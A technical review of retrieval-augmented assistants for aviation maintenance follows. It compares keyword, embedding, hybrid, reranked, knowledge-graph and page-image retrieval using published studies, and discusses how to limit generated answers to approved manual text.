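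Embeddings work better than BM25 when the technician and the manual use different words. A technician may ask about "fluid weeping from the pump" when the manual's heading is "External leakage, hydraulic pump". The two phrases share only the word "pump", which occurs throughout the chapter and so barely helps BM25 find the right section. An embedding model trained on enough text places "weeping" near "leakage", so it can match the question to the heading.

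In *STELLA*, Kim (2026) tested this difference on about 2.4 million passages from NASA technical reports on aerospace, each about 100 tokens long. Kim chose 500 passages rich in technical terms and had GPT-5 write two questions for each, one using the passage's technical terms and the other describing them instead. For example, the second question might refer to a chemical substance burned to propel a rocket instead of using the word "propellant".

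The score is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a search for placing the right passage near the top of the first ten results. When only one passage is right, it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1). First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29, and a passage outside the first ten earns nothing. These are the average scores for questions in English:

| Search method | Question uses the technical terms | Question describes them |
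|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | 0.545 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron (8 billion parameters) | 0.841 | 0.735 |
| Arctic-Embed-2.0-L (0.6 billion) | 0.785 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (8 billion) | 0.779 | 0.608 |
| BGE-M3 (0.6 billion) | 0.764 | 0.492 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral (7 billion) | 0.751 | 0.568 |
| mGTE (0.3 billion) | 0.682 | 0.462 |
| mE5-instruct (0.6 billion) | 0.591 | 0.361 |

BM25's score fell by almost a third, as expected, when the questions described the technical terms instead of using them. Of the seven embedding models, only three beat BM25 on questions that used the terms, and three still lost to it on questions that only described them. An embedding model can therefore be worse than keyword search even on questions that don't use the technical terms, which are the ones developers choose it to handle. Larger models did not always do better. Arctic-Embed has less than a tenth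 of the parameters of SFR-Embedding-Mistral but outscored it on questions that used the terms.

When questions about procedures used the right terms, BM25 scored 0.886 and the best embedding model scored 0.888. Maintenance questions are often of this kind. When such questions described the terms instead of using them, BM25 fell to 0.609 and the best embedding model to 0.787.

Kim also translated the questions into six languages, which matters for operators whose staff work from English manuals but ask questions in their own language. The best model averaged 0.801 when technical terms stayed in English and 0.612 when everything was translated. Technicians who know the manual's English term should therefore use it in their questions.

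STELLA is a better guide to retrieval in aviation than general tests are, but it differs from a store of maintenance documents. A model wrote every question from a passage that answers it, so none of the questions are vague or unanswerable. The passages come from research reports, which rarely contain the sets of near-identical instructions that make manuals hard to search, and Kim removed all tables and figures. A developer should use the results to decide which embedding models to try, then compare those models with BM25 on questions from the operator's technicians.

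### Combining the two searches

Since the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both. Their scores are on different scales: a cosine lies between −1 and 1, whereas BM25 has no fixed upper limit. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only a passage's position in each list:

score = Σ 1/(60 + rank), summed over the lists in which the passage appears

The constant is usually 60, which keeps the difference in score between first and second place small. A passage therefore gains more from ranking well in several lists than from ranking very high in one. In the example below, each search returns its best 15 passages.

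| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 | 0.0311 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 | 0.0317 |
| C | 2 | Not in the list | 1/62 | 0.0161 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 1/75 + 1/75 | 0.0267 |

Passage B ranks first after fusion, although neither search put it first. This is often reasonable, because a passage that matches both the words and the meaning of a question is a good candidate. Each search must return more passages than the model will receive, or the fusion has too few candidates to combine. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), which applies the method to finding software tools, takes 15 candidates from each search to produce a final five.

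In aviation, the danger is that the only passage covering the exact part number in the question can be left out. Suppose this is passage C. The embedding search missed it, so it ranks below passage D, which came last in both lists. With lists of 15, every passage that appears in both ranks above every passage that appears in only one, so if five or more appear in both, C is left out of a final selection of five. A simple safeguard is to detect part numbers and task numbers in the question and reserve places for passages that contain them exactly.

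*The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) measured how often combining two searches makes the result worse. It compared several ways of combining BM25 with an embedding model on seven public test collections, whose subjects include medicine, finance and scientific claims. The best method scaled the two scores and averaged them, giving more weight to the embedding score. With the study's main embedding model, this method beat embeddings alone on average in every collection. Yet on 8–21% of questions, depending on the collection, it ranked the relevant documents lower than embeddings alone did. On 13–48% of questions, it did worse than whichever single search was better for that question.

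Rank fusion did worse than this average wherever the embedding model was clearly the stronger of the two searches. It beat embeddings alone only where the two searches were about equally good. Rank fusion discards the scores, so a passage that one search ranked first by a wide margin counts no more than one that barely ranked first.

None of the seven collections was about aviation, and Chauhan and Agarwal did not test the answers a model would generate from the results. Most of the damage was to the order of the documents, while the share of relevant ones in the first ten stayed about the same on average. A change in order may matter little if the model receives all ten, but a model that receives only three will not get a passage that has dropped from second place to fifth.

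These results are a reason to measure each search separately before combining them. On STELLA, BM25 and Arctic-Embed performed similarly when questions used the technical terms, and this is where rank fusion is most likely to help. When questions described the terms instead, BM25 performed far worse than Llama-Embed-Nemotron, and rank fusion could easily make retrieval worse. Kim recommends combining the two kinds of search but did not test a combination, so STELLA does not show whether combining them helps.

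Automatically choosing the better search for each question would avoid the problem, but Chauhan and Agarwal could not do this reliably. Simple features of a question and its results predicted failure only weakly, and a predictor trained on some collections did even worse on another. A part number in the question is a clearer signal than most of the features they tried, so a fixed rule for part numbers is still worth testing.

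### Reranking

Because the system computes each passage's embedding before anyone asks a question, the embedding may not capture the one word that matters. A reranker is a second model that processes the question and a passage together and scores the passage's relevance. It can give a lower score to a passage about an unmodified aircraft when the question concerns a modified one. Because the reranker has to run once for every pair, systems apply it only to the best candidates from the first search, and it cannot recover a passage that is not among them.

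The airworthiness-regulation system reranks 20 candidate passages and gives the best three to Qwen2-7B, a small open model. The improved splitting brought accuracy to 60.19%, adding keyword search raised it to 66.49%, and adding reranking raised it to 70.19%. The team added the parts in a fixed order, so reranking might have shown a larger gain if they had added it earlier.

The overall figure combines very different results for each type of question. The finished system correctly answered 87.47% of multiple-choice questions and 83.76% of true-or-false questions, but only 34.18% of fill-in-the-blank questions. The fill-in-the-blank result is the most relevant, because a technician who asks for a torque value has no list of options to choose from. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any of the expected keywords.

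The search found about 80% of the relevant provisions, up from 45% for a basic system. Some errors still occurred when the search succeeded. In one case, the retrieved clause limited cabin pressure altitude to 8,000 feet under normal operating conditions, but the model ignored the condition and gave the wrong answer. In another, the model shortened "load amplification factor" to "load factor", which is a different quantity.

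Reranking did not reliably undo the harm from combining searches either. Chauhan and Agarwal examined three collections in which a strong reranker improved every search method. It repaired the results for 71–90% of the questions that the combination had originally harmed, but it harmed the results for others. The share of questions on which the combination did worse than embeddings alone fell by a third in one collection and did not fall in the other two.

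Reranking can go badly wrong, as it did in a system that Teixeira, Parente de Oliveira and Nascimento built to answer questions about Brazilian air traffic and its rules (*Challenges in the Convergence of LLMs and Knowledge Graphs*). For regulations, a reranker discarded any text that scored below 0.7 for relevance and kept at most five results. A summarising step then limited the response to 512 tokens.

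The researchers asked the system which items count as major repairs or alterations to an airframe under RBAC 43, the Brazilian maintenance rule. The system gave an irrelevant answer with reranking and summarising switched on, but returned the correct list from the regulation when both were switched off.

This failure occurred on one question, and Teixeira and colleagues did not switch off reranking and summarising separately, so nobody can tell which step caused it. The reranker could have scored the right passage below the 0.7 threshold and discarded it, or the summary could have dropped items from a long list. The researchers judged the answers by hand and report no error rates. The larger test on airworthiness regulations is better evidence that reranking helps on average. The Brazilian case is a reason to test each added step on its own and to be especially wary of summarising, because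 approved data often depends on exact wording and complete lists.

### Knowledge graphs

Passage search returns separate pieces of text. A knowledge graph stores entities, such as aircraft, components and faults, and the relations between them. Each fact has the form (entity, relation, entity), for example (hydraulic pump, installed on, aircraft 1207). A program can follow these relations from one entity to another to connect facts that are spread across several passages.

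In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) compared graph-based retrieval with passage search on aviation maintenance data. They took samples of 100 to 500 records from a set of 2,748 FAA incident records, each one to three sentences long, and had GPT-4o extract entities and relations for the graph. Each relation is weighted by the number of times it occurs. For example, "water in the fuel system" leads to "engine quit" with a weight of 8, and "fuel tank sumps frozen" leads to it with a weight of 21.

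To answer a question, the system finds the entities whose embeddings are closest to the question's and follows their links to neighbouring entities. It keeps the most heavily weighted links that still connect the entities and turns those links into text for the model. It also adds summaries of closely connected groups of entities.

The test had 83 questions about patterns across the whole dataset and 50 about what to do when a particular fault occurs. Three small models answered the questions using passage search, the graph or neither, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the pattern questions, every model scored higher with the graph than with passage search, according to both judges. Gemma-3, the strongest of the three, averaged 4.31 with the graph and 4.12 with passage search when GPT-4o was the judge. For Mistral-Nemo, the gap was only 0.03.

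On the questions about faults, passage search scored higher than the graph in five of the six combinations of model and judge. With Phi-4 answering and GPT-4o judging, for example, passage search scored 4.17 and the graph 3.96. In three of the six, the graph scored below the same model with no retrieval. This fits how the graph works, since combining many records into a general picture removes the detail that a specific action requires.

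The evidence for the graph is weaker than the consistent ranking suggests. GPT-4o built the graph, wrote the questions about patterns and was one of the two judges. When the number of records grew from 100 to 500, Gemma-3's score with the graph rose only from 4.34 to 4.37. If the scores reflected accurate knowledge of the dataset, five times as many records should have raised them more. The judges may have scored the answers partly on how broad and well organised they sounded.

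For the questions about faults, Ai and colleagues also deliberately kept the correct repairs out of the store, to see whether the models could infer an action from similar incidents. In one example, the reference answer is to replace a high-pressure fuel pump and run a vibration diagnostic. A maintenance assistant with no approved instruction for that fault must abstain rather than infer a repair, but an abstention would have scored badly in this test.

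Iyengar and colleagues built a much larger graph from 68,681 accident records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, covering 1990 to November 2025. It has 205,922 entities and 137,241 relations, or about three entities and two relations per record. This suggests that the graph mainly repeats columns of the original table, such as the aircraft and its manufacturer, and contains few links between causes.

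A language model translates the user's question into a formal database query. One advantage over similarity search is that a query for accidents at one airport applies an exact condition, which the user can inspect. The query can still be incomplete. When Iyengar and colleagues asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles, the query filtered by airport and manufacturer, but the results had an empty location field and no manufacturer column. The model replied that it could not answer from the data, which was right given what it had received.

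The same aircraft type can also appear under different names, such as "B737-800", "737-800" and "Boeing 737-800", and a query for one name misses records under the others. The program flags pairs of names with a similarity of at least 0.8, and a person has to merge them. This manual step is worth keeping because "737-700" and "737-800" also look very similar, and merging them would mix up two different aircraft types. The paper claims better accuracy than a language model alone but gives no accuracy figures.

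The Brazilian study used one large graph for many regulations, and the question about RBAC 43 failed on that graph. For accidents, Teixeira and colleagues first searched for the relevant report and then built a small graph from that report alone, which they found more precise. The two parts used different documents and questions, so the comparison does not show that the smaller graph caused the improvement. Most of the improvement may have come from finding the right report first.

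In *A Knowledge Graph*, Majeti, Wende and colleagues (2026) propose a guide to helicopter troubleshooting that combines a graph of fault causes and maintenance history with embedding and keyword search. A graph suits troubleshooting because a fault in one system often shows up in another. The abstract gives no results.

For finding maintenance instructions, a graph is more promising when it records relations between documents, such as which revision replaces which and which directive changes which task. Huwiler and colleagues organised their software documents this way, linking each document to its versions and each version to its changes. They also tested a general-purpose graph, built from entities and relations that a language model extracted from the text. The general graph answered 64% of the questions correctly, six points more than ordinary retrieval, while the version graph answered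 90% correctly. On changes that no change log mentioned, the general graph scored 10% and the version graph 60%. An aviation operator could build a version graph largely from the records its document controller already keeps.

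## Retrieving drawings, tables and manual pages with vision-language models

An exploded view of a hydraulic pump may contain little more than outlines, leader lines and numbered callouts, so keyword and embedding searches have almost no text to match. With a vision-language model (VLM), the system can index and search images of every page.

### What text extraction loses

To index a PDF as text, a program first extracts the words, using optical character recognition (OCR) if the page is a scan. It then identifies headings, paragraphs, tables and figures, and groups the text into passages. *ColPali* (2024), which introduced a widely used form of page-image search, describes a common basic setup that discards figures and tables as noise.

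OCR recovers the words in tables and figures but can lose their arrangement. In a torque table, the row shows which bolt size a value applies to, and the column shows which kind of fitting. If the OCR program outputs the headings and numbers as one string, the model has no reliable way to match them. Drawings lose more information, because OCR reduces an exploded view to a list of callout numbers without the lines that connect them to parts.

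Even imperfect extraction is better than discarding the tables. On a collection of financial reports in the ColPali tests, keyword search with BM25 scored 0.440 on nDCG@5 when the index contained only running text, and 0.627 when it also contained OCR text from tables and images. Switching from BM25 to an embedding model lowered both scores. A developer can also have a VLM describe each figure, but this can take dozens of seconds per page, and the description may omit the part a technician later asks about.

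### How page-image retrieval works

ColPali shrinks each page to 448 × 448 pixels and divides it into a 32 × 32 grid of patches. A VLM processes the 1,024 patches together and produces an embedding of 128 numbers for each one. When a question arrives, the model produces an embedding for each token in it.

The system then scores every page in two steps, which *Towards Storage-Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2025) sets out clearly. For each question token it finds the most similar patch on the page, and then it adds up these maximum similarities. The method is called MaxSim:

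score(q, p) = Σⱼ maxᵢ (**q**ⱼ · **p**ᵢ)

Here **q**ⱼ is the embedding of the question's j-th token and **p**ᵢ is the embedding of the page's i-th patch. Suppose a technician asks about the torque of the pump bolts. With invented similarities for the three important words, two pages might compare like this:

| Question token | Best patch on the torque table | Best patch on the exploded view |
|---|---|---|
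| pump | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| bolts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| torque | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The torque table ranks first, although the exploded view is a better match for "pump". The score doesn't depend on where the matching patches are on the page, so a page that mentions the pump at the top and the torque of another part at the bottom can also score well.

The search also returns whole pages rather than the relevant row or callout, as *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) points out. A developer can colour the patches by similarity to show which parts of the page matched the question. This heatmap helps explain why the search returned a page, but the page may still not contain the answer.

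Shrinking an 11-inch page to 448 pixels leaves a callout number 2 mm high only about three pixels tall. ColPali might find the right drawing from its title and general appearance but be unable to read its callouts, so the system should pass the original full-resolution page to the model that writes the answer.

Page images also need a much larger index. ColQwen2, a later model in the same family, produces about 768 patch embeddings per page by default. A 961-page manual would need about 738,000, and the operator has to recompute the embeddings for every page that a revision changes.

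### Page images compared with extracted text

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé et al., 2026) compared retrieval from extracted text with retrieval from page images, using 26,000 pages and 3,099 questions from ten collections, one of them about industrial maintenance. The fairest comparison uses Jina-v4, a model that can index either format. On the maintenance documents, its nDCG@10 score was 0.384 with extracted text and 0.504 with page images.

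Reranking reversed that result. A text reranker raised the text score to 0.532, while an image reranker raised the image score to 0.509. An operator that already has good text search may therefore gain more from adding a reranker than from replacing its index.

*Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) found that text worked better than page images on scientific papers, which averaged 947 tokens per page. Page images generally worked better on the ViDoRe documents. The paper suggests that dense text and specific questions favour text search. A maintenance manual has both dense pages and pages with little text, so a developer should test the two separately.

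A model can misread the correct page, and better retrieval cannot fix that error. When Loison and colleagues supplied the correct pages as images, Gemini 3 Pro answered 68.2% of the maintenance questions correctly, as judged by an LLM. With the same pages as text, it answered 66.4% correctly.

The models were also very poor at showing where their answers came from. Loison and colleagues asked two of them to draw boxes around the evidence, then scored the overlap with human-drawn boxes from 0 to 1. The better model scored 0.089, while human annotators averaged 0.602 when compared with each other. Technicians should therefore not rely on a model's box around a callout, and the assistant should open the whole drawing and let them find the part.

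### The Cessna 172 study

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* directly tests page-image retrieval on an aircraft manual. Researchers at Purdue and Clemson universities used ColQwen2 to index all 961 pages of the maintenance manual for Cessna 172s built from 1996 onwards. For each question, the system retrieved five pages and passed them as images to GPT-4.1, which wrote the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 400 questions with reference answers from the manual, 100 each on procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. Two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics with Cessna 172 experience reviewed them and revised any that seemed unrealistic. The table gives page-level recall for each type of question.

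| Type of question | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50% | 91.50% | 95.00% |
| Diagrams | 47.33% | 75.50% | 84.00% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.50% | 90.50% | 94.50% |
| Specifications | 77.50% | 95.00% | 100.00% |
| All questions | 68.95% | 88.12% | 93.37% |

The paper's discussion gives the overall recall@5 as 92.87%, but the results for the four types average 93.37%, so the higher figure is probably correct.

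Diagrams were the hardest to find, even though page images are supposed to help with them most. The first result was the needed page less than half the time, and about one needed page in six was missing from all five results. One query was for the figure showing the installation of the AHRS, a unit that measures the aircraft's attitude and heading. The search returned pages of text about the unit instead. The right drawing was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and did not name the unit. In the procedure, the drawing was called only Figure 201, a number that recurs in every chapter.

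A second failure involved a caution about installing the GIA 63, an avionics unit. The procedure began on page 333, two figures followed, and the caution appeared on page 336. The search found page 333 but not page 336, because it scored each page separately. Three of the other four results were about different equipment and only mentioned the GIA 63.

Both failures call for storing the task title with every part and retrieving the whole task when one part matches, as already suggested for long tasks in text. Here the parts include the drawings, and each reference such as "Refer to Figure 201" needs a link to the figure's page.

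The recall figures probably overstate how well the system would do with technicians' own questions. Claude wrote the questions from the manual, so they tend to use its wording and details. For example, one question is which figure shows a 0.25-inch notch in a door's weatherstrip, a detail that a technician who had not seen the figure would be unlikely to mention.

Other tests suggest that the way questions are written affects scores. Loison and colleagues had many of their questions written from summaries, without sight of the pages. On their maintenance documents, ColQwen2 scored only 0.383 on nDCG@10, compared with 0.834 on the similar nDCG@5 in the Cessna study. The way the questions were written explains only part of this gap, because the documents and the number of relevant pages per question also differ. *NanoVDR* (2026) describes a similar drop between versions of the ViDoRe benchmark.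 The best models scored above 0.90 on the first version and between 0.57 and 0.65 on the next two, which relied less on questions written directly from a page.

The Cessna study also used a single edition of one manual, so it didn't test whether the search could choose between revisions. It reports no text search on the same questions, so we don't know whether page images did better than BM25 would have. A newer model would probably raise the scores. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reports that the leading model in February 2026 averaged 0.634 on ViDoRe V3, compared with 0.447 for ColQwen2.

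On a basic processor without a graphics card, retrieval took 11.9 seconds on average and writing the answer took another 5.0 seconds. Each question cost less than one US cent. The researchers did not time technicians using the system, so the study does not show how much search time it would save.

### An antenna procedure written from drawings

One question was how to remove a VHF radio antenna. The procedure is on page 337. The search returned pages 338, 331, 339, 726 and 725, so GPT-4.1 received drawings of the antenna installation but not the procedure.

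| Manual, page 337 | GPT-4.1's answer |
|---|---|
| Set the MASTER switch to OFF | No such step |
| Remove the four screws and washers | Disconnect the coaxial connector from the base of the antenna |
| Pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect the coaxial connector | Remove the screws and washers |
| No further step | Lift off the antenna and gasket, then check for leftover hardware |

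The answer looks reasonable because most of its parts are in the drawings. But a drawing of an installed antenna does not show that the power must be off or what order to do the work in, so the model filled in a plausible sequence of its own. It put the connector first, although in the manual the technician reaches the connector by pulling the antenna away from the fuselage.

This was a retrieval miss followed by a failure to abstain. The answer cited real figures, so a technician who checked them would have found an antenna, screws and a connector, but no sign that a step was missing.

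Retrieving the pages immediately before and after each result would have fixed this case, because page 337 comes just before the top result. It would not have fixed the GIA 63 case, where the caution was three pages after the nearest relevant result. Retrieving the whole task is safer than adding a fixed number of pages. The system also needs a rule that it may give procedural steps only when it has retrieved the text of the procedure.

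### Why the similarity score is weak evidence of safety

The researchers scored 100 of the answers with BERTScore, which compares an answer with a reference answer by the similarity of their tokens. Like MaxSim, it matches each token to the most similar token on the other side. Precision P is the average of these similarities over the tokens of the answer, and recall R is the average over the tokens of the reference. The final score combines them:

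F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The mean F1 was 0.872, which the paper presents as 87.20% semantic similarity. This does not mean that 87% of the answers were correct.

One question was about the torque range for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts. GPT-4.1 gave the correct range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, and added the table and column it came from. The answer scored 0.866, below the mean, because the reference contained only the range and had nothing similar to the extra words. A wrong number in the same sentence would have changed only a few tokens, so the score would probably have been about the same.

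The reference for another question included an instruction to keep two-piece fuel injection nozzles together as matched assemblies and a warning against mixing components from different nozzles. GPT-4.1's answer omitted the warning but still scored higher, at 0.870.

Mean BERTScore by question type also does not reflect retrieval quality. Specification questions had the lowest mean, 0.863, despite perfect recall@5. Diagram questions had the worst recall but scored slightly higher, at 0.866.

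Nagy, Spyridis and Argyriou (2025), in *Cross-Format Retrieval-Augmented Generation in XR with LLMs for Context-Aware Maintenance Assistance*, found the same problem with BLEU and METEOR, two other scores that compare wording. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower because their answers were long, even though the answers contained the correct information. Anyone testing a maintenance assistant needs to check each value, condition and step separately, in addition to any overall score.

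### When the manual does not name the tools

Maintenance manuals usually leave the choice of ordinary hand tools to the technician. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026), adds tool suggestions to the same kind of system, using 279 pages of the manual and illustrated parts catalogue for a Lycoming IO-360-N1A engine. This manual does not list hand tools, and it often names special tools, such as the ST-115 for propeller flange bushings, only at the step that needs them.

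Ha and Islam built a table of tools by hand so that the model would not have to guess them. They looked up the type and size of each bolt, screw and plug in the parts catalogue, then worked out which tool it needs. A half-inch bolt, for example, needs a 3/4-inch socket or wrench. After GPT-4.1 has written a procedure, a separate program looks for the manual section and task in the answer and adds the tools that the table lists for them.

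The suggestions were complete for six of eight test questions. For a general question about cleaning, the answer named only one task, so the program missed two hex keys needed for another task in the section. For crankcase maintenance, it missed two special tools for the same reason.

In the cleaning case the program output "None", the same result it correctly gave for tasks that need no tools, so a technician could not have told the two cases apart. The program should give different outputs when a task needs no tools, when the table has no entry for it, and when the answer did not identify the task clearly enough.

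In another test, the system listed the correct tools for removing a cylinder, but its procedure stopped at a page break because the search had not found the next page. A technician who sees a complete tool list could wrongly assume that the procedure is complete too.

The suggested hand tools have weaker support than the procedure because the manual does not name them. Some size conversions came from general sources, including an off-road parts seller and a plumbing supplier. The parts catalogue leaves some sizes uncertain, such as the slot width of certain screws, and the table does not show when a bolt is hard to reach without an extension. Ha and Islam say that maintenance experts must review the table before anyone uses it. The assistant should label these suggestions as inferred and show the catalogue entry behind each one.

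### Models that guide drones

VLMs can also interpret aerial views, and some researchers use retrieval to help the models choose where a drone should fly. *CLOSER-VLN* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests such a system on CityNav, a benchmark in which a simulated drone must find a target in a city from a written description. An attempt succeeds if the drone ends within 20 metres of the target.

At each step, GPT-4o uses the instruction and a simplified map built from aerial images to propose a direction. A second, smaller VLM checks whether the direction fits the instruction, agrees with the map and avoids backtracking or leaving the area. If the direction passes all three checks, the drone moves. When the drone is close enough to estimate the target's coordinates, a simple distance check replaces the second model.

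The system retrieves only after a proposed action fails a check. It searches a collection of past cases from the benchmark's training data, each with a map or image, an instruction, the correct action and the reasons for it. GPT-4o receives the most similar case and an analysis of the error, then tries again. The drone carries out the third proposal even if the checker rejects it.

On the test areas that the system had not seen before, changing these parts had the following effects:

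| Version of the system | Success rate | Average final distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 24.76% | 85.03 m |
| With retrieval at every step | 26.96% | 97.25 m |
| With the checker, no retrieval | 29.24% | 77.26 m |
| Full system | 32.01% | 71.42 m |

The checker alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. Retrieving a case at every step raised the success rate slightly but left the drone farther from the target on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant cases. The full system succeeded in only about a third of attempts, compared with 25.90% for the best earlier system in their comparison.

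The checker itself made many mistakes. In a test on 1,000 proposed actions, it rejected 85.5% of the 613 wrong ones but accepted the other 89 or so. It also rejected about 79 of the 387 correct ones.

In one failed attempt, the drone was told to fly near a landmark called the One Stop Building, which had a complicated outline and stood at the edge of the map. GPT-4o proposed flying northeast, and the checker misjudged the building's boundary and accepted the move. The drone crossed the target area without stopping. Because the checker did not reject the move, the system never retrieved anything.

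Retrieval would have helped little even if the checker had objected. A past case can show how to reason about a direction, as it did in another attempt, where the system corrected a move's direction from northwest to east. But a past case describes a different scene and cannot supply the position of this building's edge. The search for a similar case also depends on the system's own description and image of the scene, so a misreading can lead it to the wrong case. GPT-4o and the checker work from the same map, so an error in the map can mislead both. Correcting a misread scene requires new evidence about the scene itself, such as another view or an independent position measurement.

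Li and colleagues report no flights with a real drone. CityNav uses images of real cities, but the benchmark results do not cover wind, other aircraft or a lost data link. They ran the experiments on a server with four large graphics processors and leave reducing the delay on a drone's own hardware for future work. In the simulation, the worst result of carrying out a rejected move is a failed attempt. A real drone would need a safe default after the third rejection, such as holding its position or handing control to a pilot.

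## Limiting what the system may say

In the antenna example, GPT-4.1 could leave out the step for switching off the power because the system let it write a procedure in its own words. A developer can rule out many such errors by restricting the output. The assistant can open the approved page without writing anything, quote an exact extract, or answer in its own words with citations.

| Form of output | Errors it rules out | Errors that remain |
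|---|---|---|
| Open the approved page | Invented, altered or missing text, because the page appears exactly as approved | The right task is missing from the results, or the technician opens a similar task or one for another aircraft |
| Quote an exact extract | Words and numbers that are not in the document store | The extract comes from the wrong task or revision, stops before a condition, or does not answer the question |
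| Write an answer with citations | None completely | All of the above, plus invented values, missing or reordered steps, and citations that do not support the text |

The row on exact extracts applies only if a program copies the text out of the document. If the model generates the quotation instead, it does so token by token and can change a digit.

For maintenance instructions, the best default is for the system to open the relevant page. The technician has to read the approved page anyway, so a written answer saves little time and adds a source of error. Exact quotation suits regulations, where the wording matters and the user may need only one definition. Written answers are most useful when the material is spread across several documents and the user has time to check each one.

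### Opening the approved page

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a tool for searching maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) tasks that works beside an airline's certified manual viewer. The tool embeds each task using its title and the headings above it, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal". Headings change less often than procedures, so most embeddings stay valid after a revision.

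When a technician types a question, an embedding search selects 50 candidate tasks. An LLM receives the question and the candidates' titles, headings and task numbers, and outputs only a list of positions, such as [3, 15, 7]. It never receives the procedures, so it cannot misquote them. If the output is not a valid list, the program keeps the order from the embedding search. The technician then picks a task and opens it in the certified viewer.

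The preview is a weak point in this design because it lets technicians read a VLM's transcription of the task from the PDF before they open the viewer. On 40 manuals for the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 families, the transcription had a character error rate of 1.85%. Many of these errors may be harmless, but a wrong digit in a torque value would not be. A safer preview would show only the title and applicability, or an image of the original page.

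For an automatic test, Jo took 8,229 tasks from public indexes of Boeing 737 maintenance and fault-isolation manuals. GPT-4o wrote 49,643 search queries for them, some with deliberate typing errors.

| Search method | Right task ranked first | Right task in the first five | In the first five, maintenance-manual queries with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46.8% | 73.1% | 63.4% |
| Embedding search | 60.7% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
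| Embedding search, reranked by Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 91.0% | 88.1% |
| Embedding search, reranked by Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 91.6% | 89.0% |

The 4-billion-parameter model ranked the right task in the top five almost as often as the 70-billion-parameter model, so an operator could run this step on modest hardware. Even the larger model ranked the right task first only 79% of the time, so the tool should always show a list rather than open the top result automatically. The tool often failed on tasks with nearly identical titles, such as cleaning tasks that differ in tools or maintenance stage, because the index doesn't include the procedure text that would distinguish them. It also ignores the aircraft's configuration, so it would need the applicability filter described earlier.

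Jo then tested the tool with ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline, who had one to ten years of experience. Each technician received the official titles of ten tasks, reworded them as everyday search queries in English and in Korean, and looked for each task in the results. The manuals were in English.

| Language of the query | Right task in the first five | Right task in the first ten | Mean time |
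|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7% | 95.9% | 14.2 s |
| Korean | 84.0% | 86.0% | 22.2 s |
| Both | 86.3% | 90.9% | 18.0 s |

Ten people doing ten tasks in two languages should produce 200 searches, which is the number in Jo's 2025 preprint, but the published results cover 197. Even if the three missing searches all failed, the success rate for the first ten results would only drop to 89.5%.

The technicians estimated that finding such a task normally takes them 6.35 minutes, and that it took 15.41 minutes early in their careers. Jo therefore reports time savings of 95% and 98%. These are the least reliable figures in the study, because they compare logged times with estimates from memory. The technicians also knew the title of the task, so they could recognise it immediately, whereas someone starting from a fault has to work out which of ten similar tasks applies. The study took place in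 a laboratory with a mock viewer and without the time pressure of real maintenance.

Failed searches also add time. If a technician spends 18 seconds on the tool and then searches manually for 6.35 minutes in the 9.1% of cases where it fails, the average rises to about 53 seconds. By the technicians' own estimates, that would still cut search time by 86%.

Many failures came from workplace shorthand. One technician looking for "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal" typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where "L2" meant the second door on the left. An operator could try expanding its own abbreviations and position codes before the search.

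### Quoting an exact extract

Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025), in *SEBRAG*, developed a method at Airbus Protect and the University of Toulouse in which the model selects an extract and a program copies it. The program first numbers every word in the retrieved passages. The model then outputs a document identifier and the positions of the first and last words it wants:

substring(document, first word, last word)

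In the paper's example, someone asks what a light aircraft is used for, and the model should select words 149 to 153, "sporting, recreation and tourist flying". The extract is exact and answers the question, but it omits the rest of the manual's sentence, which limits the aircraft to daytime flight under visual flight rules. Quoting a torque value without its footnote would be the same kind of error. To prevent this, the program can widen every extract to the full sentence, the table row with its headings and notes, or the step with its warnings.

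Signé and colleagues first tested whether models could use the function. They gave each model five passages and the exact words to extract. Llama 3.3 70B returned exactly those words 59% of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size did so 76% of the time. Without numbered words, the rates were 3% and 6%. In a simpler design, which the study did not test, the model would output a quotation and a program would reject it unless it matched the source character for character.

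Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the main test's 100 questions about a light aircraft's maintenance manual, and people checked them. Llama's extracts matched the reference answers less closely than its ordinary written answers, scoring 0.369 on ROUGE-L compared with 0.458. DeepSeek's extracts scored higher than its written answers, 0.354 compared with 0.295. ModernBERT, a much smaller model trained to mark where an answer starts and ends, scored 0.367, so using a large model to extract answers brought little benefit in this test.

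Extraction improved consistency with the source. It raised Llama's score on HHEM, an automatic measure where 1 is best, from 0.836 to 0.939, and DeepSeek's from 0.794 to 0.931. Text copied from a passage cannot contradict that passage, so most of the remaining shortfall from 1 is probably due to errors by the scoring model.

An extract can be consistent with its source and still be the wrong answer. The method requires the model to extract something even when the passages contain no answer, a problem that Signé and colleagues leave for future work. An aviation version would need a "no answer" option and a way to combine extracts when an answer is spread over several passages.

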